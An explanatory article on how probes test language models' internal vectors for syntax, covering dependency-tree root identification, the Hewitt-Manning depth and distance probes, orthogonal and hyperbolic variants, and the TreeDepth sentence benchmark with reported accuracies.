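# Root identification and tree-depth estimation as tests of syntactic knowledge in language models

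## Parse trees, layers and probes

Root identification and tree-depth estimation test what information about grammar a language model's internal vectors contain. Both rely on a parse tree, a diagram that shows which words of a sentence belong to which. In root identification, a small classifier receives the vectors that the model computed for a sentence and picks the word at the top of the tree, which in English is often the main verb. In tree-depth estimation, it predicts how many levels the tree has. Language models normally receive no trees in training and learn only to predict words from other words. So if the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, researchers take that as evidence that the vectors contain some information about sentence structure. The tests are part of a large literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews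 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

### One sentence, two kinds of tree

A dependency tree links words directly to other words. Each link runs from a head to a dependent, for example from a verb to its subject or from a noun to its article. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, give the conditions for such a structure to count as a tree: one word, the root, has no head; every other word has exactly one; and a single path leads from the root to each word. The sentence "The cat that the dog chased slept" has this dependency tree:

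```
slept                  0   (root)
└── cat                1
    ├── The            2
    └── chased         2
        ├── that       3
        └── dog        3
            └── the    4
```

The links follow Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used standard for annotating dependency trees in many languages. "Cat" hangs from "slept" as its subject. Under UD's guidelines for *acl:relcl*, its label for a relative clause, the verb of the clause hangs from the noun that the clause describes, so "chased" hangs from "cat". The word "that" stands in for the cat and hangs from "chased" as its object.

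Distance in the tree can differ from distance in the sentence. A single edge joins "cat" and "slept", although four words separate them. "Chased" is next to "slept" but two edges away from it in the tree.

The number beside each word is its word depth, the number of edges between it and the root. Tree depth is the length of the longest path from the root down to a leaf, so each sentence has only one. Here it is 4, because "the" lies four edges below "slept". Researchers call both quantities "depth". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, use word depths and contrast this with an earlier task by Conneau and colleagues, now known as the TreeDepth benchmark, which tests whether a sentence's tree depth can be predicted from a single vector.

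Authors also differ on where to start counting. Hewitt and Manning count edges from the root word, which therefore has depth 0. The Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* guidelines place a notional ROOT node above the sentence and attach the root word to it, and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) likewise describes the parse of an n-word sentence as a tree with n+1 nodes. Counting from the extra node gives "slept" depth 1 and the whole tree depth 5. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, define tree depth as a positive integer, which fits a count from 1 better, since a one-word sentence has depth 0 when the count starts at 0. The starting point doesn't affect the ranking of words by depth, but it matters when comparing exact values between papers.

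The other kind of tree, the constituency tree, groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In brackets, the example looks roughly like this:

```
(((The cat) (that ((the dog) chased))) slept)
```

In a constituency tree, the top node is the whole sentence and words appear only at the bottom. There is no root word to identify, so root identification needs dependency trees. Tree depth can be measured in both kinds of tree, but the values differ. The longest path has five edges in the bracketing above and four in the dependency tree. The difference is larger for "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", which Jurafsky and Martin draw both ways. Its dependency tree has a depth of three edges and its constituency tree has a depth of seven, because the constituency tree has extra nodes for intermediate phrases and parts of speech. No fixed rule converts one depth into the other.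 *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes conversion between the two frameworks as heuristic and lossy, and a result about depth in one may not hold in the other.

### Where the correct answers come from

A treebank is a collection of sentences with a parse tree for each. According to Jurafsky and Martin, annotators either draw dependency trees by hand or correct the output of an automatic parser, and a few early dependency treebanks were converted automatically from constituency trees. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection. For other languages, and increasingly for English too, researchers use Universal Dependencies (UD). The first UD release, in January 2015, had 10 treebanks in 10 languages. The project's *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. The next release, *Universal Dependencies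 2.18* (Zeman and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,337,062 sentences.

Roots and depths don't need separate annotation, since a few lines of code can compute them from the tree, but the "correct" answers then depend on the treebank's conventions. UD makes content words the heads and attaches function words to them, so in "He is a wreck" the root is "wreck", and "is", the only verb, is a leaf. Kulmizev and Nivre discuss a variant, Surface-Syntactic UD, that follows the older practice of treating function words as heads. A classifier that picked "is" as the root would be wrong under UD but right under this variant. Coordination requires a more arbitrary choice. In "He came home, took a shower and immediately went to bed", the three verbs have equal standing in principle, as the UD guidelines acknowledge, but a tree can have only one root, and UD chooses the first verb.

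### How a sentence becomes vectors

A transformer first splits text into subwords, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so that a common word is usually one piece and a rare word several. Each piece gets a vector, which the model revises in a series of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions in the sentence into each vector. The vector for one word or subword at one layer is called a hidden state. Most of this research examined Google's original English BERT. This model has a vocabulary of 30,000 subwords, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Masked Language Models*. If each of the seven words in the example is a single piece, BERT computes 84 hidden states for them.

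The nodes of a parse tree are words, so probes need subword vectors to be combined into word vectors, usually by averaging them. Hewitt and Manning did this and noted that their scores are therefore a lower bound on what is possible with BERT's vectors. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) also averages subword vectors.

Researchers estimating tree depth often want a single vector for the whole sentence, and deriving one from many vectors is called pooling. *Vector Norms as an Approximation of Syntactic Complexity* compares three sources: the average over all tokens (the pieces of text the model reads), the vector of the root word, and the vector of a special marker that BERT places before the text. Part of BERT's training was to judge from the marker's vector whether two stretches of text belonged together, so Jurafsky and Martin expect it to carry information about the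 whole sequence. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, dropped that part of the training, so the argument for using the marker is weaker there.

Averaging the word vectors does not preserve tree depth, which is the maximum of the word depths. Suppose a weighted sum of the numbers in each word's vector gave exactly that word's depth. The same weighted sum applied to the average vector would give the average depth, which is 15/7, or about 2.1, in the example, while the tree depth is 4.

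The type of model determines how much of the sentence a hidden state can reflect. BERT is an encoder, with attention running in both directions, so the vector for each word can draw on the whole sentence. Meta's Llama models are decoders, as are the models behind most chatbots. A decoder predicts the next token, so the vector at each position can draw only on that position and the ones before it. In "The dog chased the cat", "chased" is the root, at depth 0, but in "The dog chased by the cat slept" it modifies "dog" and has depth 2. A decoder has processed the same three words when it computes the vector for "chased" in each sentence, so the two vectors are identical, and a classifier that uses only those vectors cannot get both depths right. It might still find the root of the longer sentence if the vector for "slept" marks that word strongly enough as the main verb. A decoder has processed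 the whole sentence only at the last token, so that position is the natural source for a sentence vector.

Most of the evidence comes from encoders. In the database that Graichen and colleagues compiled, BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%, although studies of decoders have dominated in later years.

### What a probe is

One way to test a model's knowledge of grammar is to examine its predictions. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that tracks the subject should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Kulmizev and Nivre class this as a test of behaviour. Probing is a test of representation, which uses the model's hidden states instead of its predictions.

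1. Take a trained language model and freeze it, so that nothing in the later steps changes its parameters.
2. Run the sentences of a treebank through the model and store the hidden states of one layer.
3. Compute the label for each sentence or word from its tree: the root, the word depth or the tree depth.
4. On one part of the treebank, train a small model, the probe, to predict the labels from the hidden states.
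5. Score the probe on another part, which it has not seen.

The language model M turns an input x into a hidden state h = M(x), and the probe f turns h into a prediction y = f(h). Only f is trained to predict properties of the parse tree. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer to see where in the model this information is easiest to read.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, predicts a number from a BERT vector by multiplying each of the 768 entries by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A small neural network adds at least one intermediate stage with a non-linear function, which lets it combine entries in more ways. For example, if two entries had the same sign for main verbs and opposite signs for all other verbs, a network with a few hidden units could use them to tell the two groups apart, but no weighted sum of them could.

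La Malfa and colleagues give the usual reason for choosing a weaker probe, which is that researchers want to know which features are immediately available in the vectors, and a weak probe can find only features that are more or less ready-made. They also mention the criticism that linear probes are too simple. Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same vectors, but they wanted to find out only whether tree distances and depths correspond to distances and lengths in the vector space after one linear transformation. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* relaxes the restriction to linear transformations, and *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* compares linear and non-linear versions. A poor score with a linear probe may only mean that the information has a more complicated form, while a good score with a powerful probe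 may owe a good deal to what the probe itself learned.

### Why the root and the depth

Many probes are trained to recover the full tree. La Malfa and colleagues add root identification and tree-depth estimation as easier tasks, since each extracts a "single unit" of information from the tree. A seven-word sentence has 7⁶, or 117,649, possible dependency trees, but only seven possible roots and six possible tree depths, from 1 to 6. A probe that recovers the full tree, including the direction of its links, also recovers the root and the depth, but many incorrect trees have the same root and depth as the correct one.

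The root is a single word and the depth a single number, but both depend on the whole parse. "The cat slept" has the root "slept" and depth 2. Adding the relative clause "that the dog chased" after "cat" raises the depth to 4 but does not change the root. Adding "I think" before the original sentence instead makes "think" the root and raises the depth to 3. In these sentences, neither spelling nor part of speech determines whether a word is the root, and sentence length limits the depth but does not determine it.

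A good root score would suggest that the layer's hidden states distinguish the main predicate from the other words, including other verbs, in a form the probe can decode. The example sentence is a fair test of this because a probe that had only learned to pick the first verb would choose "chased". A good depth score would suggest that the vectors also encode how deep the embedding goes. As Graichen and colleagues stress, decoding a feature from a representation does not show that the model uses it, so neither score would show that the model relies on this information when it predicts words.

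## Finding the root and the depth of each word

Hewitt and Manning use one tool, the depth probe, for both tasks. It estimates the word depth of every word in a sentence, and the word with the smallest estimate counts as the root. They tested it on BERT and on ELMo, a slightly older language model built from recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word. Both models date from 2018 and newer ones have long replaced them, so their scores are only of historical interest, but much later work uses the method or builds on it.

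### From a hidden state to a depth

The probe is a single weight matrix, B, which is the same for every word and sentence. Given a sentence's hidden states at one layer, it works as follows.

1. Multiply the vector h of a word by B. The result, Bh, is a new vector in which every entry is a weighted sum of the entries of h.
2. Square the entries of Bh and add them up. The sum, written (Bh)·(Bh) or ‖Bh‖², is the squared length of the new vector and serves as the predicted depth of the word.
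3. Repeat this for the other words and take the one with the smallest predicted depth as the root. Hewitt and Manning ignore punctuation marks at this step.

If B turned the vector for "chased" into (1.2, 0.4), for instance, the predicted depth would be 1.2² + 0.4² = 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.6. Real vectors are much longer. In BERT-base, the 12-layer version, h has 768 entries. Bh has as many entries as h in the main experiments, so the probe has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000.

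Training sets these weights. For a sentence of n words, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is the average absolute error:

```
loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ | depth(wᵢ) − ‖Bhᵢ‖² |
```

Dividing by n stops long sentences from counting more than short ones. Hewitt and Manning sum the loss over batches of 20 sentences and adjust B by gradient descent, for at most 40 passes through the training data.

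Papers print different versions of the probe's formula, so anyone reproducing the probe should be careful which one they copy. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, omit the absolute-value bars. Taken literally, their version has no minimum, because lengthening the vectors would always lower it. Li, Yin and Lin (2023), in *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics for Understanding the Mechanisms*, square the error, which penalizes a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones.

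The loss weights the root the same as any other word. An error of 0.3 on the root adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.3 on an article at the bottom of the tree, so the choice of root is a by-product of estimating all the depths.

### The example sentence

These two sets of invented predictions for "The cat that the dog chased slept" differ only in the values for the two verbs.

| Word | True depth | Predictions with the right root | Predictions with the wrong root |
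|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| cat | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| that | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| the | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| dog | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| chased | 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| slept | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the probe predicts a depth of 0.3 for "slept", it correctly identifies the word as the root, because that is the smallest predicted depth. None of the predictions is exact, and the average error is about 0.26, but every word that should be deeper than another has a larger predicted depth.

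A probe can rank the words of a sentence well and still miss the root. If it predicts a depth of 0.7 for "chased" and 0.8 for "slept", it picks "chased" as the root, and the sentence gets no credit for root accuracy, although the two predictions differ by only a tenth of a level. The predictions still correctly order 17 of the 19 pairs of words whose true depths differ. The two mistakes place "chased" above "slept" and above "cat". The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, drops from 0.98 to 0.84.

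### Why a squared length

Like depth, a vector's length has a minimum of zero and no upper limit. If the root lies near the zero point, deeper words can lie further out. Hewitt and Manning describe length as the natural form for depth because it puts the words of a sentence in order. Words at the same depth need only have transformed vectors of the same length, so the vectors for "The" and "chased", which both have depth 2, may point in quite different directions.

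The reason for squaring was at first practical. Hewitt and Manning found that squared lengths matched the exact depths better than plain lengths did, and left it to others to explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offer a geometric explanation. Put the root at the zero point. For every edge of the tree, take a step of length 1 from the head to the dependent, in a direction perpendicular to all the other steps. On the path from "slept" down to the second "the", this gives:

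```
slept     (0, 0, 0, 0)    squared length 0
cat       (1, 0, 0, 0)    squared length 1
chased    (1, 1, 0, 0)    squared length 2
dog       (1, 1, 1, 0)    squared length 3
the       (1, 1, 1, 1)    squared length 4
```

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a word's vector equals the number of steps from the root, which is the word's depth. The squared distance between two words' vectors equals the number of edges between the words. For example, the vectors for "slept" and "chased" differ in two entries, and the words are two edges apart.

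Plain Euclidean distances can't exactly match the distances in every tree. If a head has three dependents, each should be at distance 1 from the head and distance 2 from the other dependents. Two dependents fit only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of the head, which leaves no place for the third. Coenen and colleagues prove more generally that for any power of the distance below 2, some tree has no exact arrangement.

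This construction explains squared distances better than it explains squared depths. A vector can have any length, so plain lengths can match any list of depths without squaring. For the depth probe alone, the reasons to square are that Hewitt and Manning found it works better and that it is convenient to use one geometry for depths and distances. The construction also doesn't show that BERT arranges words this way. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's distance transformation to BERT's vectors and found that the average squared distance for a single edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the ideal value is 1.

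Counting the root as depth 0 also means that B would have to send the root of every sentence to the zero vector, whatever the word means, because only the zero vector has length zero. Li and colleagues count the root as depth 1 instead, which lets roots lie anywhere at distance 1 from the zero vector. They show that the choice between 0 and a positive number considerably changes the geometry in their own variant of the probe, which compares the predictions with the nearest list of depths that a tree could have.

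### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with baselines that contain some useful information but shouldn't be able to parse. BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. The correlations are Spearman correlations between true and predicted depths, averaged over sentence lengths from 5 to 50 words.

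| Source of the vectors | Root accuracy | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo word embeddings, no context | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of those embeddings | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

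The left-to-right chain is a tree in which every word is attached to the word before it. Its root is always the first word, which is rarely the correct root in English. The correlation of 0.27 shows that later words tend to be somewhat deeper, but position alone is a weak predictor of depth.

ELMo computes its context-free embeddings from the spelling of each word alone, so they contain no information about the rest of the sentence or the word's position in it. A probe on these embeddings gives a word the same depth wherever it occurs, but it still finds the root in 54.3% of sentences. It can learn, for example, that a verb such as "said" is often the root and "the" never is, which is enough to find the root when a sentence has only one plausible candidate.

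So more than half of the roots in this treebank are predictable from word identity alone, and a root accuracy of 50% or 60% would not be evidence of sentence structure. A context-free probe fails when the same words can form different trees. "The cat that slept chased the dog" contains the same seven words as the running example, but its root is "chased". The probe assigns each word the same depth in both sentences, so it picks the same root for both and must get at least one wrong.

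For the third baseline, Hewitt and Manning replaced each word's embedding with a weighted average over the whole sentence, halving a word's weight with every step of distance. Averaging didn't raise either depth score. The untrained recurrent layer did better. It is the same size as ELMo's first layer and mixes information from across the sentence, but its weights are random. Its depth correlation of 0.75 is high for a network that has learned nothing about language, and it is a fairer comparison for BERT's 0.89 than zero.

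Training a layer of this size reduced the share of wrong roots from 35.6% with random weights to 13.5% with ELMo's first layer, and BERT-large reduced it further to 9.9%. The context-free embeddings miss 45.7% of roots, so BERT-large removes almost four fifths of their errors. This is good evidence that its vectors reflect a word's role in its particular sentence as well as which word it is.

### Trees without a root

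Depths alone don't determine the tree. In the example, "that" and "dog" have depth 3 and two words have depth 2, "The" and "chased", so the depths would allow "dog" to hang from "The". To find out which words belong together, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, the distance probe. It uses the same kind of matrix but applies it to the difference between two word vectors:

```
predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
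loss = (1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ | edges between wᵢ and wⱼ − predicted distance(i, j) |
```

The loss covers all pairs of words, so the probe must also predict distances between words far apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning convert the predicted distances into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They score it by UUAS, the share of correct edges it recovers regardless of direction. The left-to-right chain scores 48.9%, because about half of all edges join neighbouring words. The scores are 59.8% for the untrained recurrent layer, 77.0% for ELMo layer 1, 79.8% for BERT-base layer 7 and 82.5% for BERT-large layer 15.

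The distance probe can't identify the root of a tree. The distance from "cat" to "slept" is the same as the distance from "slept" to "cat", so it doesn't show which word is the head. If the correct edges for the example are kept but the root is changed from "slept" to "chased", the result is still a valid tree with the same distances. A seven-word sentence has seven such trees, one for each possible root. Hewitt and Manning saw this as an advantage because linguists disagree about some heads, such as whether a preposition or its noun heads a phrase, and distances depend less on those decisions.

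### Combining depth and distance

Kulmizev and colleagues combine the two probes to get a rooted tree with directed links. They make the word with the smallest predicted depth the root. For every pair of words, they allow a link only from the word with the smaller predicted depth to the other, and score it as the negative of the predicted distance between them. A standard algorithm, Chu-Liu-Edmonds, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

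Every permitted link goes from a word to one with a greater predicted depth, so the links can't form a loop. The procedure therefore amounts to choosing as each word's head the nearest word, by predicted distance, among those with a smaller predicted depth.

Suppose the distance probe were perfect on the example sentence. The rule would then recover the whole tree from the depth predictions that give the right root. With the predictions that give the wrong root, "chased" has no head, and "slept", at 0.8, can only attach to "chased", at 0.7, although the two are two edges apart. "Cat" is equally close to both verbs and could attach to either. The other four words still get the right heads. So one small error in depth makes at least two of the seven attachments wrong.

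Kulmizev and colleagues applied this method to 13 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. They scored the trees by unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words that get the right head. With BERT, the score passed 79% for some languages, but Turkish reached only 52% and Chinese 51% under UD annotation. ELMo did worse throughout, with a maximum of 65% for Hindi.

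Another method finds the root without using depth. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, train a linear classifier to predict the grammatical relation between each word and its head, with "root" as one of the labels. The word with the highest probability for "root" becomes the root, and the method then builds the tree from there by repeatedly adding the word closest to the part already built. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses the same procedure. Unlike the depth probe, this classifier learns directly from examples of roots and other words, and it also labels the links.

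The classifier method reached an average UAS of 67% over 13 languages, three points below Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' reimplementation of the depth-and-distance method. They attribute this gap to the classifier method's simpler way of building the tree. A full parser that also retrained BERT averaged 91%. On languages that the probe had not trained on, the classifier method scored about two points higher than the depth-and-distance method.

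The classifier's errors on the root resemble the confusion of "chased" with "slept". About 70% of the roots were verbs, and the classifier confused these with certain verbs in subordinate or loosely attached clauses twice as often as the full parser did. Those other verbs have the right part of speech and act like roots within their own clauses, and only the wider context shows that they are not the root of the sentence.

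### Separating rotation from scaling

A matrix with hundreds of thousands of weights reveals little about where in the vector the depth information lies. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrite the probe to make this visible. Their starting point is a standard fact of linear algebra: multiplying by any matrix B amounts to a rotation Vᵀ, then a stretching or shrinking along each axis, then another rotation U (either rotation may include a reflection). The final rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so it can go:

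```
‖Bh‖² = ‖U D Vᵀh‖² = ‖D Vᵀh‖² = Σⱼ (dⱼ · (Vᵀh)ⱼ)²
```

This leaves one rotation, V, and a list of scaling factors d₁, d₂ and so on. Limisiewicz and Mareček train both directly and add a penalty to the loss that keeps V close to a true rotation. Because a rotation doesn't change lengths, the size of each factor shows how much its axis contributes to the predicted depth. They call the result an orthogonal probe.

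The orthogonal probe predicted depth as well as the original on BERT-large and the English Web Treebank, a UD collection of online text. The correlations were 0.858 and 0.856 for depth, and 0.842 and 0.843 for distance. Without the rotation, the scaling factors gave a depth correlation of only 0.459, so BERT's own axes aren't aligned with depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained the probes on randomly generated trees, where a good score on the training data can only come from memorising. On these trees, the depth correlation was 0.206 for the original probe and 0.136 for the orthogonal one.

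Most of the scaling factors fell to nearly zero during training. The depth information was unusually concentrated, and 137 of the 1,024 axes were enough to keep the full score. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty for using many axes, 26 axes still gave a correlation of 0.856, two gave 0.832, and one gave 0.822. The penalty hurt the distance probe much more. At the strongest setting, that probe kept 14 axes and its score fell to 0.746.

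A probe with a shared rotation can also be trained on several tasks together, with separate scaling factors for each. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe on depth and distance in four structures at once: parse trees, a hierarchy of word meanings, word order and random trees. In layer 16, it used 62 axes for depth in the parse tree and 126 for distance, with 48 used for both. With another probe, trained only on depth and distance in the parse tree, they built directed trees using Kulmizev and colleagues' method and reached a UAS of 77.51% from a single round of training. This probe's undirected edges were slightly less accurate, with a UUAS of 80.86% compared with 82.47% for an orthogonal probe trained on distance alone.

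### A single direction

If one axis captures most of the information about depth, we can use a simpler probe. An ordinary linear probe, w·h + c, can be fitted to word depth by regression. The weights w define a direction in the vector space, and the further a word lies along it, the greater its predicted depth. The root is again the word with the lowest value. This probe involves no squaring, and a standard formula gives the best weights without gradient descent.

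Regression differs slightly from Limisiewicz and Mareček's one-axis probe, which squares its single reading. After squaring, −1 and 1 both mean depth 1, so deeper words can lie on either side of the root, whereas in a regression they must all lie on the same side. The full depth probe is even more flexible because it adds up the squares of many readings, so two words can reach the same depth through different readings.

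Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, use the regression version on a task outside grammar. They had language models find paths through small trees of numbered nodes, and predicted the depth of each node from the models' vectors. They reduced the vectors to the ten directions of greatest variation, then fitted a single direction by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, this predicted depth well on trees of the same size as in training.

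On larger trees, the correlation for depth fell to about 0.2 to 0.3, while the distance probe kept most of its accuracy. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance depends only on the relative position of two nodes, while depth needs a stable reference to the root. If so, depth probes might be less accurate on sentences deeper than those in the training set. But the pattern did not hold on two other tree tasks in their data, where the correlation was 0.911 for depth and only 0.371 for distance.

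### What later probes kept

Later work has kept the linear map and the squared distance almost unchanged. Hewitt and Manning found that a distance probe gained nothing from more than 64 or 128 dimensions after the transformation, and 64 has become a common choice. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses 64 dimensions with the original distance formula, as do Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained distance probes on the Penn Treebank for five models, including the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J, and computed the share of recovered edges for each grammatical relation rather than one overall score. The share was lowest for the relation between a verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where both verbs are candidates for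 the root.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct change to the depth probe by changing the shape of the space. It measures a word's depth by its squared distance from the centre of a hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of words in a tree can also grow exponentially from level to level, so deep trees fit with less crowding. On Hewitt and Manning's data, root accuracy rose from 88.0% to 91.3% for BERT-base layer 7 and from 90.1% to 91.7% for BERT-large layer 16. The depth correlation for BERT-large stayed at 0.89.

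The context-free embeddings didn't benefit from Chen and colleagues' probe, which had a root accuracy of 53.5% on them, compared with 54.3% for the original probe. Chen and colleagues conclude that their probe is not simply a stronger parser, and that the original probe may underestimate the syntactic information in BERT. For the root, the underestimate would be a few percentage points.

Other studies change the probe's output or training target. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) apply the distance probe to the 7-billion-parameter decoders Llama-2 and Mistral, alongside a Polar Probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) applies depth probes to the steps of a reasoning process in Qwen3-14B. It compares training on the exact depth, on depth as one of several classes, and on only the order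 of the steps. Training only on order removes the requirement that a predicted value match a number of edges, which matters much more for measuring a tree's depth than for finding its root.

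## Estimating the depth of a whole sentence's tree

A depth probe estimates the depth of each word, but most researchers estimate the depth of the whole tree from a single sentence vector. The standard test is the TreeDepth task. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed it in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* as one of ten tasks that test which properties of a sentence can still be read after an encoder compresses it into one vector. A small classifier receives the vector and chooses one of eight depths, from 5 to 12.

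### Building the benchmark

Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a large collection of books and parsed them automatically with the Stanford Parser to get constituency trees. They used 100,000 sentences to train the classifier, 10,000 to tune its settings and another 10,000 to test it.

One of their examples is long but shallow. It opens with "But right now, for the time being", continues with the subject "my past, my fears, and my thoughts" and ends with "were my business". Including punctuation, it has 22 tokens, but its depth is only 5:

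```
1  ROOT, a node above the sentence
2  the whole sentence
3  were my business
4  my business
5  business
```

The list in the subject makes the sentence longer but not deeper, because its three items are at the same level. The seven-word sentence "The cat that the dog chased slept" has a depth of 7, counted in the same way. Its levels are ROOT, the whole sentence, "The cat that the dog chased", "that the dog chased", "the dog chased", "the dog" and "dog".

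These two sentences are exceptions, since longer sentences usually have deeper trees. That is a problem for the test because a classifier can easily recover length from a vector. In another of the ten tasks, a classifier sorted sentences into six bands by length. It was right 66.6% of the time given only the average of the word vectors, and over 99% of the time with some trained encoders. If length predicted depth, a good depth score might show only that the vector encodes the sentence's approximate length.

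To prevent this, Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences by what they call structured sampling, to remove the correlation between length and depth. They don't describe the procedure, but the principle is simple. If most sentences of depth 12 in the books are long and most of depth 5 are short, keeping a larger share of the short sentences of depth 12 and the long ones of depth 5 brings the mix of lengths in the two groups closer together.

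The sampling seems to have worked, since a classifier given only the number of words scored 18.1%, barely above the baseline of 17.9% from always choosing the most common depth. If the eight depths were equally common, that baseline would be 12.5%, so the classes can't be quite as balanced as the paper describes them.

The best possible score is harder to determine because the parser makes mistakes. One of the authors, who had linguistic training, checked 200 test sentences and found that the parser had annotated 84% of them correctly, which Conneau and colleagues use as an estimated upper limit. With only 200 sentences, the margin of error is about five percentage points in either direction. A classifier can also exceed this estimate by learning to reproduce the parser's regular mistakes.

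### The first results

Most of the encoders in the study were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions and produce a vector for each word. One version, BiLSTM-max, forms the sentence vector by taking the largest value of each entry across all the word vectors. Conneau and colleagues trained copies of the network on different tasks, froze them, and then trained linear and small neural-network classifiers on the sentence vectors.

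| Information available to the classifier | Small neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, no context | 37.1% | 32.3% |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on inference | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on English-German translation | 52.3% | 46.9% |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on parser output | 63.8% | 54.6% |

The averaged word vectors score twice as high as always guessing the most common depth, although they contain no information about word order. Particular words explain only part of this improvement, since a simple classifier based on which words occur in the sentence reached 24.1%. Conneau and colleagues suspect that more general features of words, such as part of speech, explain the rest. A sentence with several verbs and a relative pronoun is probably deeper than one with a single verb, whatever the words are.

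The small neural network beat the linear classifier by 3 to 9 points in every row, so a weighted sum can't capture all the information about depth.

Depth was also much harder to predict than the top of the tree. In a related task, the classifier chose among 20 options for the sequence of phrases directly below the sentence node. The translation encoder scored 82.2% on that task, compared with 52.3% on TreeDepth. Conneau and colleagues point out that identifying the top of the tree requires only a rough division into chunks, whereas depth depends on details down to the deepest leaf.

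### How an untrained encoder can beat a trained one

The untrained BiLSTM-max has random weights, but its input is pretrained word vectors, which are already informative. The random recurrent network changes each word's vector according to the words around it, which Conneau and colleagues describe as a form of positional encoding. This scrambles the input and adds some information about word order, but nothing in the process favours meaning over structure.

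Training favours some information over the rest. In the inference task, the encoder is trained to help decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Information about which words occur is useful for this, and the inference encoder kept it well. From the encoder's vector, a classifier could tell which of 1,000 words the sentence contained 87.3% of the time. Exact tree depth is of little use for inference, and the encoder scored 4.6 points lower on it than its untrained counterpart. Encoders trained to reproduce their input or to predict neighbouring sentences also scored slightly below the untrained encoder, at 45.5% and 44.6%.

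Translation had the opposite effect. The scores were 50.9% for Finnish, 51.7% for French and 52.3% for German, so the target language made little difference. A translation system has to identify which words belong together before reordering them, which may be why its vectors keep more structure.

The untrained encoder's advantage depends on taking the maximum over the BiLSTM's vectors. When Conneau and colleagues used only the last vector, the untrained version scored 28.5%, below every trained version. An untrained convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words instead of processing them in sequence, also scored below all its trained versions.

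The fair baseline for BiLSTM-max is 46.2%, the accuracy of the same network with random weights. Translation training adds six points to that, though it seems to add 34 when the baseline is always guessing the most common depth.

The encoder with the highest score was trained to produce written-out parse trees. Those trees came from the Stanford Parser, which also supplied the labels for TreeDepth, so the training task was very close to the test. Conneau and colleagues say the encoder's high scores on this and several other tasks are probably an artefact. On four of the other tasks, it exceeded the estimated ceiling, which suggests that it had learned the parser's mistakes. On TreeDepth it stayed 20 points below the ceiling, so there is no such direct sign of copied mistakes, but it had the same unfair advantage. Even this encoder lost information about the trees, since the classifier using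 its vectors got the depth wrong in more than a third of sentences.

### Depth as a number

TreeDepth treats depths as separate labels. In training, the classifier gets no credit for a near miss, and it can never predict a depth of 13. Regression avoids both limits by predicting a number. For a sentence vector v, the prediction is w·v + c, and ridge regression chooses w and c so as to minimize:

```
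Σₛ ( depth(s) − w·vₛ − c )² + α‖w‖²
```

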